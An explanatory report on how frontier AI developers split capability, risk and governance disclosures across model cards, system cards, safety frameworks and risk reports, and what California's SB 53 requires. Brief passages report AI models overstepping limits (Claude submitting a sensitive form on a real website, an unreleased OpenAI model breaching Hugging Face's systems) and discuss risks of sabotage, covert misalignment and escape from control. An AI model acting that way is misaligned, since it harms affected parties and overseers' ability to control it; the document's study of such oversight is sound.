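# Combined versus separate disclosure documents for frontier AI systems

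## What do AI companies disclose about frontier systems, and what would combining it mean?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish test results, known dangers, safeguards and the policies meant to govern a release, usually across several documents. A reader judging a single release may need one document about the model, another about company policy and a third about the company's overall risk, each with its own date. Some people want companies to merge these into one report, while others prefer separate documents or a short common form with links to longer ones. Most claims about which format works better rest on argument, because nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison for frontier AI.

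Companies also write down far more than they publish. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) points out that outsiders may not see a company's internal documentation, even when it is complete, and that published documents may omit the most relevant details. Changing the format of the public documents would not by itself lead companies to disclose more.

### Capability, risk and governance

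Capability information covers what a system can do. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported that it probably could not do so yet.

Risk information covers what harm could follow from a capability and how likely that harm is once safeguards are in place. In the same card, OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which had minimal safeguards, with the version it launched. The early version gave more detailed guidance on illegal activities. The launched version was much safer in most cases, but OpenAI conceded that its safeguards were limited and "remain brittle in some cases". This comparison is a qualitative judgement about risk. Risk is separate from capability because the same ability can be more or less dangerous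 depending on who has access and what the safeguards block.

Governance information covers who makes decisions, what rules they follow, and who oversees them. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the company's safety policy has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Readers learn from this who could object to the company's choice of reviewer, but nothing about any particular model.

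Release decisions involve all of these kinds of information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The inconclusive test result is information about capability, the danger that remains with the safeguards on is a question of risk, and the choice to release the models anyway is a matter of governance. An outsider who wants to check the decision needs all three, and needs to see how each led to the next.

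### The documents, in the order they arose

Model cards were the first of these disclosure documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. They were responding to cases such as commercial face-recognition software that made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, a flaw discovered only after the software was in use. Their template has nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data, training data and ethical considerations. They wanted test results broken down by group (by age and race together, for instance) so that an average could not hide a failure. They gave two small worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. They left a lot to the developer's discretion, offering the headings as suggestions to adapt as needed and accepting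 that a developer might not be able to provide details of its training data.

Researchers at Meta followed with the system card in February 2022. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that gives an overview of a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. Meta's reason, given in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), was that most products run on several models at once, and the same image classifier can do different work in a harmful-content filter and a post recommender. A card for the classifier alone would not show that difference. Meta's pilot covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed, and the company hoped that both experts and ordinary users could follow it.

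OpenAI adopted the name "system card" for a safety assessment, whereas Meta had used it for a document explaining a product to its users. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to an earlier card for DALL·E 2, an image generator, and the GPT-4 card of March 2023 applied the format to a frontier language model. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI credited both model cards and system cards, counted use policies, access controls and monitoring as parts of the system, and drew on more than 50 outside experts who had probed the model for dangers. For frontier models, "system card" now usually means a document like OpenAI's, which is published with a release and describes the model and its safeguards, normally with safety tests. Companies still use the term inconsistently. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) found 22 Meta system cards, mostly explaining how Facebook and Instagram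 work, alongside the release documents of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Microsoft publishes much the same information as "Transparency Notes".

Model cards and system cards describe existing models and systems, while a safety framework is a standing policy on what a company will do about severe risks, including risks from models it hasn't built yet. Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A framework usually pairs a threshold with measures the company will take if a system reaches it. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 8, covers systems that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic commits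 to maintaining filters against misuse and a set of security controls for such systems.

Periodic risk reports date from 2026. A risk report assesses the danger from all of a company's models together. Anthropic, for example, has committed to publishing its Risk Reports every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

An evaluation report describes the question, method and findings of a single test. A technical report describes at greater length how a company trained a model and how well it performs. In a transparency report, a company publishes facts that someone else has specified. Some laws require frontier developers to publish one, and researchers have proposed a voluntary version called Foundation Model Transparency Reports.

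### What a document describes, and what prompts it

Much of the later disagreement comes from two properties of these documents: the unit each one describes (a model, a system, or a whole company) and the trigger, which is the event that leads the company to publish it.

| Document | Question it answers | Unit | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | What is this model for, and how well does it do it? | Model | Release |
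| System card | How does the model behave with its safeguards, and what did safety tests find? | Model plus safeguards | Release |
| Safety framework | What will the company do if a model becomes dangerous? | Company | Adoption or revision of the policy |
| Risk report | How much danger do the company's models pose at present, taken together? | Company | Calendar date, with extra updates when needed |
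| Transparency report | What are the facts that the law or scheme asks for? | Depends on the law or scheme | Depends on the law or scheme |

Whether a disclosure covers a single model or a whole product determines what readers can conclude from it. In GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a router passed each request to one of several models. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a 2026 newsletter essay from the AI Research Center, notes that the system card's main evaluations covered particular models in the product. Results for one of those models don't necessarily hold for the model a user reaches through the router.

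Disclosure about a company as a whole can include things that a release document for a single system is unlikely to cover. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that risk comes from software, hardware and governance practices acting together, and that a model can do harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. The obvious example is internal deployment, where a company uses a model it built. If only a release triggers publication, a company can use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish anything about it.

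Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to review slow-moving things such as governance and safety culture periodically, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing software continuously. They are writing about audits, but published documents also cover matters that change at different speeds. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. A single document containing the policy text would have gone out of date with each new version, even if the company had not released a model in the meantime. Separate documents can also become inconsistent when the policy changes. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so anyone reading an assessment from earlier in the year has to work out which wording it used.

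### Three meanings of "combined"

People who call for combined disclosure may mean one document, one web location, or one set of required fields. A company can have any of these without the others.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI (2023) published at the model's launch, includes the whole system card after the appendix, so one document covers capabilities, dangers and safeguards. Combining the documents did not require OpenAI to disclose any particular detail. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, records that OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training or the method of building the dataset.

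Publishing separate documents in one place on the web is a weaker kind of combination. Meta's *System cards* page gathers separate cards for text generation, image generation, feed ranking and other systems, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is on the company's site for deployment safety. Readers of such pages know where to look, but the documents may still have gaps. Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models, is an extreme case. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* cites a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards there, in which the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those that developers filled in least often.

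Required fields specify what developers must disclose, whichever document it appears in. NTIA compares them to the nutrition label on food. Every package carries the same entries, and nobody needs to collect the packages in one place. AI developers have had no such label. Meta's card for its LLaMA model listed the training data by source, with 67 percent from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5 percent from the code site GitHub. For the successor, LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", so a reader can't compare the two even though the same company published the same type of document. NTIA adds that a reader often can't tell whether a gap reflects a decision to withhold information or a real difference between systems.

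A shared core relies on this third meaning, since it is a fixed set of fields, the same for every company, with links to longer separate documents. Proposals can also mix the meanings. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want a system card that serves as a single source of truth, with standard identifiers for safety flaws that the developer has fixed, but they would let the model card be either a subsection of the system card or a linked document.

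An integrated report, as the term is used for AI disclosure, presents capability, risk and governance information together and connects it, so that a reader can follow the reasoning from a test result to the judgement about risk and then to the decision. A 300-page PDF that doesn't make these connections is not integrated.

A decision Anthropic made in February 2026 shows how its separate disclosure documents connect. Its policy at the time set a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the point at which a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Once a model crossed it, the company had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than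 it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The threshold was in the policy, the doubts were in the system card, and the risk assessment was in the sabotage report. Anthropic used an entry on a page of policy updates to explain how they fitted together.

Besides combining those documents in one file, an integrated report would have to state which results bore on the threshold, how much doubt they left, what the policy required in that case, and who made the decision. It would also have to be precise about versions. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* lists the questions a buyer may still have after reading a long set of documents: which model did the developer test, which configuration will the buyer get, and do the results for the first apply to the second? The essay is commentary and reports no empirical tests, but its questions are a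 fair check on any format. Separate documents could pass this check with precise cross-references, which a single report would also need.

### Who reads the documents

Companies write for several audiences at once, and what counts as a good format depends on which of them one has in mind.

Regulators need to establish whether a company met its obligations and whether its claims are accurate. Public documents are only part of their evidence, since governments can receive confidential information that a company would never publish. In comments to NTIA, Mozilla described model cards and their counterparts for datasets as a starting point for regulators' investigations.

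Independent researchers need to know the exact version tested, the test conditions, and any unfavourable results. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes enough of this detail to show whether a finding generalises, or whether someone softened or withheld an unwelcome one. Researchers' work also matters to the other readers of these documents. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* treats accountability as a chain in which disclosure supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. If researchers can't use a disclosure document, both of those later steps are weaker.

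Business customers ask more narrowly whether a system suits their purpose and where it will fail. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, launched its "AI Service Cards" for them, promising a single place to find intended uses and limitations (AWS, 2022). A customer choosing between suppliers also needs the same facts from each, and putting one supplier's information in one place doesn't help with that. Journalists have less time than any of these readers and no contract with the company. They mostly need a clear, dated statement that they can compare with what the company said or did before.

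The public includes people who never chose to use the system. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies, and NTIA's *Standardize and Encourage Information Production* calls for plain language in anything addressed to the public. One commenter told NTIA that disclosures should come at several levels so that everyone from the general public to research experts can understand the system. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that long model cards and system cards were incredibly important but were not serving the needs of users or affected communities.

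## How do the leading companies divide the information today?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have each published a safety policy separately from the documents that accompany their models. They differ mainly in where they publish the argument connecting test results to a decision. Anthropic puts much of it in a periodic report on the whole company, while OpenAI spreads it across release documents and posts on its website.

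### Anthropic's documents

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page last updated on July 23, 2026, lists the company's public documents and matches its practices to its voluntary commitments, such as those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The Hub gathers the documents in one place without merging their contents. It offers short summaries, but readers have to open the documents themselves for test results or the wording of thresholds.

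For a new model, the disclosure document is usually a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a contents list that runs to page 210. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some safeguards for vetted users in fields such as biology. About 30 pages cover the catastrophic risks in the company's policy, nearly 50 cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intended), 27 cover the model's possible welfare, and 40 cover its scores on capability benchmarks.

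A card this broad is already a partly combined document, because it includes Anthropic's judgements about risk as well as test scores. Here Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and referred readers to its August Risk Report for the reasons.

Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is much shorter, at 21 pages. Its core is a table with three columns. The first describes a dangerous level of capability, the second summarises what Anthropic plans to do about it regardless of what other companies do, and the third lists stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

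This layout dates from the rewrite of February 2026. Earlier versions matched each capability threshold to a required set of safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic admitted that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold instead of meeting a fixed list of controls. Readers can no longer check a release against such a list, so where the company publishes its reasoning matters more.

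Anthropic publishes its plans separately, in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. One goal is to find a way of attacking its own systems that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. The company describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, and doesn't treat them as hard commitments. It changed the Roadmap in April 2026 after meeting two goals. It replaced one of them, to launch ambitious security research projects, with more detailed goals for the projects now under way. Earlier Roadmaps stay online, so outsiders can check whether a goal was met, dropped or weakened.

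Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53 and other rules. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers offensive cyber capabilities, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. The policy is better known, but it has no threshold for when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it wanted to keep the text focused on its highest priorities and would handle regulatory requirements that differ in separate documents.

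Anthropic added more types of document in 2026. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) described cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic presented it as part of an effort to publish standalone reports on model behaviour more often, in addition to system cards and Risk Reports. Another is the Public Benefit Report, which Anthropic (2026) plans to publish every year. It measures progress against the company's charter and ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It covers the company's effects on democracy and prosperity as well as safety, so it only partly overlaps with the other documents.

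### What a Risk Report adds to a system card

The Risk Report comes closest of these documents to an integrated report. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, listed what it added to the system cards. It considered safeguards together with the models' capabilities, so readers could see how the company reached its overall judgement. It covered all of Anthropic's models, including those only its staff could use, and gave an overall rating for each type of catastrophic risk.

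Because the report covered the whole company, its section on known chemical and biological weapons discussed both Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable of the older models that the company ran with weaker protections. A system card for Opus 4.6 would have had little reason to discuss Sonnet 4. But a less capable model with fewer safeguards may matter just as much to someone worried about misuse.

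| Threat | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with access to important systems | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Production of known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Production of novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic promised to support each rating with two assessments, one of marginal risk and one of absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk, as the February report used the term, is the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Reporting only marginal risk would hide the danger when a company adds little risk to an already dangerous industry. Version 3.4 of the policy uses "absolute risk" slightly differently,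 to mean the risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards, so anyone comparing reports over time should check which sense applies.

In the February report, Anthropic also judged that continuing its development and deployment passed a cost-benefit test for society, because this kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things, such as informing the world about AI. The discussion of benefits took up about four of the report's more than 100 pages, and the final risk-benefit determination took up less than one. Readers could see what the company concluded, but they had hardly enough information to work through the trade-off themselves.

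Since then the policy has specified what a Risk Report must contain. For each model in scope, Anthropic must document the threats it considered, the evidence on the model's capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place and how well they work. It must then assess the remaining risk from each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks and why. It must also review changes in its safeguards and decisions to use new models internally since the previous report, along with any Roadmap goals it missed.

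If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high but argues for going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision, and the Board and the Trust learn of it afterwards.

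Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each model release, so each report covers the company's models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The reports cover all publicly deployed models. They also cover an internal model if Anthropic itself has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of models in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. The reports can omit other internal models, so "all models" is only roughly accurate.

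Anthropic must publish some risk analyses between its periodic reports. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a risk report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models. The system card for Mythos 5.1 also has sections on how the new model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report. A reader who wants the current assessment may therefore need to read the last periodic report and everything that has amended it.

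The reports have also grown. The February contents list ended at page 102, while the August edition had 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Some of the added structure makes the reasoning easier to follow. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) opens with the changes to the policy since the previous report, including the revised thresholds. It builds its case on misalignment from eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can dispute a claim and see which conclusions depend on it. But the February report drew heavily on system cards for its evidence about capabilities, and readers who want to check those results in full still need the cards.

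### Redactions and outside review

A Risk Report can have three versions. At least 200 employees receive the full text, staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions, and the public receives one from which Anthropic may have removed more. The policy gives legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as examples of reasons to redact. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in the public version, and it aims to justify each one briefly. The February report had already partly done this by listing an entirely redacted appendix in its table of contents.

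The company wants outsiders to review the reports, but the policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version is significantly redacted. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this standard. The Trust can also request a review in any other case, though the company may keep that review private.

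Anthropic describes Risk Reports on its Transparency Hub as "subject to review by independent external parties". Someone who read only that summary could easily think that review is mandatory for every report.

The rules for a full review are fairly strong. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, must have reasons to be candid, and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They receive the report within a week after it goes to the Board and the Trust, with only the redactions needed for legal reasons. They assess the quality of the reasoning, explain where they disagree, and judge whether the public redactions were reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their commentary within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns, including any about Anthropic's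 conduct during the review.

One actual review took place on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication. According to the reviewers, the company redacted nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions while it checked the text. The veto still makes the review weaker evidence, because outsiders never learn of reviews that a company blocks. METR expects different terms for its future work with Anthropic.

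Anthropic has also committed to commissioning a third-party review about once a year. The review will check whether the company followed its main procedures but won't judge whether its conclusions were right. GovAI considered the Roadmap and the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting.

### One judgement across several documents

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. The system card calls these two levels of capability CB-1 and CB-2. A reader needs at least three documents to trace the judgement from the threshold to the people responsible for it.

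| Part of the judgement | Where it is | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Descriptions of both levels, without the labels CB-1 and CB-2 |
| Test results | System card, pages 17 to 32 | Human-run and automated tests, followed by a conclusion |
| Safeguards | System card, policy and Risk Report | The card identifies the safeguards on this release, the policy sets the minimum, and Risk Reports carry updates on the details |
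| Overall risk rating | Risk Report | An assessment of each threat across the company's models; the latest edition came out before this release |
| Decision-maker | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | The offices with final approval: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

The threshold is easy to find but harder to match to the tests. The policy doesn't use the label "CB-2", so a reader has to recognise the threshold from its description of novel weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have needed one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. For this level, the card reports automated tests such as designing RNA sequences and predicting how well the shell of a virus used in gene therapy will package its contents. These tests measure parts of a specialist's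 work, so a reader needs the company's reasoning as well as the scores to judge whether the model meets the threshold.

Information about safeguards is the most scattered. Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5, so a reader has to know what those were. In its policy, Anthropic promises at least the protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, a bug bounty, and measures against theft of the model. It publishes any changes to the details in its Risk Reports. The safeguards also depend on the configuration, since Mythos 5.1 has looser life-science safeguards for vetted users. The card's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", but its explanation of the tests describes the same configuration as having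 none.

The documents' dates complicate the overall rating. The August Risk Report came out on August 14, more than two weeks before the release, so the system card has to cover the time in between. A comparison with February relies on an older definition of the novel-weapons threat, which Anthropic then described as damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since the May revision, the threshold has covered weapons whose effects could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. February's rating of "low, with substantial uncertainty" therefore applied to a narrower range of threats than the current policy does.

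The policy gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. It lists their titles but not their names. Merging all this into one file would save readers some searching, but the company would still have to reconcile the mismatched labels and the changed definition.

### OpenAI

OpenAI also has a voluntary framework and a second one for regulators. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with a High capability. If the capability is Critical, it also needs safeguards during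 development, even if it has no plans to release the model. OpenAI tracks three areas this way: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Under the framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the Board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. OpenAI then reports how it applied the framework in the system card for each release. In the August 2025 card for GPT-5, the company treated the model's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution and described the safeguards it had added. Like Anthropic, OpenAI puts the threshold and the decision-makers in its policy, and the tests and safeguards in the card.

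OpenAI published its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices fit the requirements of California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company describes its practices through this document and the older Preparedness Framework together, but only the new one depends on legal thresholds for the computing power used in training. The two may also define catastrophic risk differently. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, to be handled through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The Frontier Governance Framework does cover harmful manipulation, but someone who read only the older framework could conclude that OpenAI no longer assessed this danger as a severe risk.

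OpenAI also announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting its voluntary framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had determined that its upcoming system, Astra, may have reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and another of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by November 18, when it described its newer practices in the post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

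The post covers matters that a release document could easily miss. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. It has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The post also mentions GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

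The post is less exact about governance. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Board committee, but doesn't specify which decisions must go to either. Posts are also less regular than Anthropic's Risk Reports. OpenAI can publish one quickly after an incident, but readers can't know when the next will appear or which facts it will include.

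### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report assessing the model against the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The card covered the model's uses, performance and limitations, and the report covered severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework itself, which defines the risk thresholds, is a third document. This division suits developers who want a short description of the model and safety researchers who want the risk assessment, but the researchers have to connect the evidence about general capability in one document with the judgement about danger in the other.

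Meta's system cards still explain products to users, while its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 contains its policy on severe risks. xAI has a smaller set of documents. In August 2025 it published a model card for Grok 4 and a Risk Management Framework.

Microsoft and Amazon both build models and sell other companies' models through their cloud services, and much of their documentation is for customers. Microsoft's Transparency Notes explain what a service can do and where it may fail. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from OpenAI's similarly named document, covers severe risks, and its annual Responsible AI Transparency Report covers the wider programme. Amazon publishes AI Service Cards for customers, a technical report with a model card for its Nova models, and a Frontier Model Safety Framework. Customers of either company can learn a lot about whether a service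 suits a task without reading its framework on catastrophic risk.

| Company | Document | Unit | Usual trigger | Length | Mainly contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card | Model and safeguards | Release | 210 pages (September 2026) | Capability, with some risk judgements |
| Anthropic | Risk Report | Company | Every three to six months | 186 pages (August 2026) | Risk, and reasons for proceeding |
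| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Company | Revision | 21 pages (July 2026) | Thresholds and governance |
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Company | Goals met or changed | – | Planned safeguards |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | Company | Legal requirements | – | Risk categories and governance |
| OpenAI | System card | Model and safeguards | Release | – | Capability and risk |
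| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Company | Revision | – | Thresholds and governance |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Company | Legal requirements | – | Risk assessment and governance |
| OpenAI | Safety posts | Varies | Company's choice | – | Safeguards, incidents and decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Model card | Model | Release | – | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework report | Model | Release | – | Risk |
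| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Company | Revision | – | Thresholds and governance |
| Meta | System cards | Product or system | Company's choice | – | How a system works |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Company | Revision | – | Thresholds and governance |
| xAI | Model card | Model | Release | – | Capability and risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Company | Revision | – | Thresholds and governance |
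| Microsoft | Transparency Notes | Service | Launch or update | – | Capability and limits |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Company | Revision | – | Thresholds and governance |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Transparency Report | Company | Yearly | – | Governance |
| Amazon | AI Service Cards, Nova model card | Service or model | Launch or release | – | Capability and limits |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Company | Revision | – | Thresholds and governance |

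### Chinese developers

Most Chinese releases have no published safety result to put in any of these places. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reported in October 2026 that 31 of 857 releases by Chinese developers, under 4 percent, had a published safety result specific to the model. The count covers only published results, so it doesn't show how many of the other developers ran tests without publishing the results. The 857 releases must also include many models well short of the frontier, so it would be unfair to compare the percentage directly with the flagship releases of a few American companies. Even so, a reader comparing a Chinese model with Claude or GPT will usually find no published result for the Chinese model.

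## Does the law ask for one document or several?

None of the four main disclosure regimes for frontier AI requires a single combined report. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties of large developers under Illinois's SB 315 start a year later. Each regime requires several kinds of information, on different dates and for different readers. The three state laws allow a company to merge some of its public disclosures, under a clause that New York and Illinois adopted almost word for word from California.

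### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. A company's duties under the law depend on its size. The full text, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

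The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A risk counts only if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A company can therefore meet the law's requirements on risk without publishing anything about bias or privacy.

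A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten topics. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from internal use. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

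The next document, the transparency report, describes a model. A frontier developer of any size must publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report consists of seven facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these is a test result, so the basic report contains less than the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

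Large developers must add summaries of four things: the catastrophic risk assessments they made under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. SB 53 doesn't define how long or detailed a summary has to be. According to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, legislators left out testing disclosure requirements that had been in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed.

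SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger a transparency report. Large developers must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office. A developer's public framework must describe how it manages the risk of internal use, but only the state receives the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

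### The clause on larger documents

Section 22757.12(c)(3) lets a developer publish the release information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". This applies to both the seven facts and the four summaries. OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore put everything California requires at a release into the system card it was going to publish anyway.

The clause permits combining documents but does not require it. A company would also comply by posting the facts and summaries on a short web page and leaving its test results in a separate technical report. The clause does not cover the framework or the internal-use summaries. SB 53 does not forbid a company from printing its framework inside a system card, but the company would have no explicit assurance that this counted as publishing the framework "clearly and conspicuously".

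SB 53 requires some of the connections that an integrated report would make. The risk assessments in a transparency report must be those the company carried out under its framework, and the company must summarise what else it did to follow the framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the transparency report doesn't have to explain why the company decided to deploy a particular model.

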